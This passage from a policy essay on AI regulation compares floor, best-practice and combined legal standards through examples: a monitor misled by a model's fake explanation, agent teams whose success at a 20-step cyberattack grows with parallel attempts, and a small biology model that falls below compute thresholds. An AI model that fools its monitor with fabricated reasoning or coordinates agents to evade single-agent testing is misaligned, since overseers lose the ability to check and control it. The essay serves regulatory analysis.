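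- **"Catch as many unauthorised actions as the leading companies do"** would make the fake explanation useless, because it would not help the monitor catch anything. But it would still forbid the model for falling short of 95, although 90 is enough.

Under a combined rule, a developer would have to meet the floor and also keep the system's reasoning readable if it reasonably could. Suppose keeping the reasoning readable would cost $30 million a year in extra computing and prevent $20 million of expected harm. The British test would normally require the developer to spend the money, but the American nuclear test would not.

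### A team that can do what one model cannot

Now take a cyberattack with 20 steps, in which a model has a 70% chance of completing each step. A tester who gives one agent (a copy of the model that works on its own) a single try at each step will see it finish the attack about once in 1,250 runs. If several agents try each step at once, and only one has to succeed, the result changes dramatically:

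| Agents trying each step | Chance of completing a step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 91% | 15% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 58% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95% |

This assumes that attempts are independent, that the agents can tell when a step has worked, and that failures do not alert the defenders. One agent could do as well by retrying each step, but it would take longer and give the defenders more time to react. Real teams can also divide the work and check each other's results, which the table leaves out.

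Testing a single agent is like testing a single battery cell. A NASA battery specialist told an NTSB forum that safety controls for one cell do not necessarily work for a whole battery, so engineers need to test at the right level and in realistic conditions.

A floor that limits the total risk a developer creates already covers teams of agents. A floor that bans the release of any model that can complete this attack does not clearly cover them, because a single agent almost always fails at it. The regulator could instead require developers to test the largest team they allow, and forbid anyone to run a larger one. An inspector could check that limit from the company's records. But a customer might build a team from three companies' models, and no developer would see the whole team, so the floor would have to bind the customer as well.

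A best-practice standard could help once somebody has noticed a danger from agents working as a team. The companies that run the most agents are likely to see new problems first, and the standard could spread their solutions to other developers. Until then, a developer could copy every safeguard the leading companies use for single models and still miss what a team of agents can do.

A combined rule would use the team test as the floor and add whatever else was reasonably practicable. Recording the messages between agents, for instance, would probably cost little compared with running the agents. Testing every possible team would be expensive, so the developer would have to argue in its safety case that it had tested the most dangerous ones. As the table shows, tests of only one or two agents may not predict how five will behave.

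### A biology model too small for the law

The last example is a model that a university laboratory trains on genetic sequences with 5 × 10²³ operations. It cannot write code or hold a conversation, but it can suggest changes that would make a virus spread more easily. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is 200 times the model's training computation, and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is 20 times as large. A floor that applies only above either threshold would not protect anyone from this model.

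Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, point out that computation tracks ability well within a given type of model. A threshold based on chatbots is therefore a poor guide to the abilities of a model trained on genetic sequences. It also does not account for how many copies of a model somebody runs, so it misses teams of agents. Thresholds can also encourage evasion, as when US law made banks report transactions above $10,000 and many people split large payments into smaller ones.

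The alternative is to define covered models by what they can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares definitions from President Biden's 2023 executive order (since revoked), two versions of California's vetoed SB 1047, and the EU's AI Act. They would treat the biology model very differently:

| Definition | What it covers | The biology model |
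|---|---|---|
| Executive order, description of abilities | Models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that work in many contexts and perform well at dangerous tasks | Not covered, because it is specialised |
| Executive order, interim threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations, or over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Covered |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations, or enough to match the general performance of a 2024 model of that size | Not covered |
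| SB 1047, final version | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, plus some modified versions of such models | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Probably not covered, because it is not general-purpose |

The executive order would have covered the biology model through its cruder count of operations, but not through its description of dangerous abilities. So defining models by ability helps only if the definition covers the right ability. SB 1047's May version compared models on tests of general performance, which a model of genetic sequences would fail however dangerous it was.

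The EU's definition is useful for other cases because the European Commission can add a general-purpose model below the threshold to the group after judging its abilities, and can change the threshold as technology improves. The main disadvantage of relying on abilities is that a developer may not know whether the law applies until it has trained and tested the model.

A workable rule for biology could use both methods. Any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations would need a short test for dangerous abilities, and the stricter duties would apply only to models that failed. Officials could also order a test of a smaller model if they had good evidence of danger. Toner and Fist describe a similar choice between a narrow definition to which models can be added and a broad one from which companies can earn exemptions. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds can only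 rise, so they do not allow models to be added to a narrow definition.

Once the law covers the laboratory, a floor standard could prohibit it from publishing the weights of a model that passes the dangerous level, and require it to vet every user. Having only five staff would not exempt the laboratory. If it could not afford the security, it would have to let a better-equipped institution host the model, or not run it.

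Applying a best-practice standard would first require identifying the leaders. If they were the big chatbot companies, the laboratory might have to install conversation filters even though its model cannot hold conversations. If they were other biology laboratories that publish their weights so that colleagues can check their work, following them would mean publishing a dangerous model. As with the 787, the most useful expertise may be in another industry. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, already screen orders for dangerous sequences.

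A combined rule would keep the ban on publishing dangerous models and require practical precautions for less dangerous ones. A laboratory that studies crops would have to leave data on human viruses out of its training data, because doing so would barely affect its work. A laboratory that designs vaccines may need that data, but it would have to justify keeping it and show who could use the resulting model and what would stop them from misusing it.
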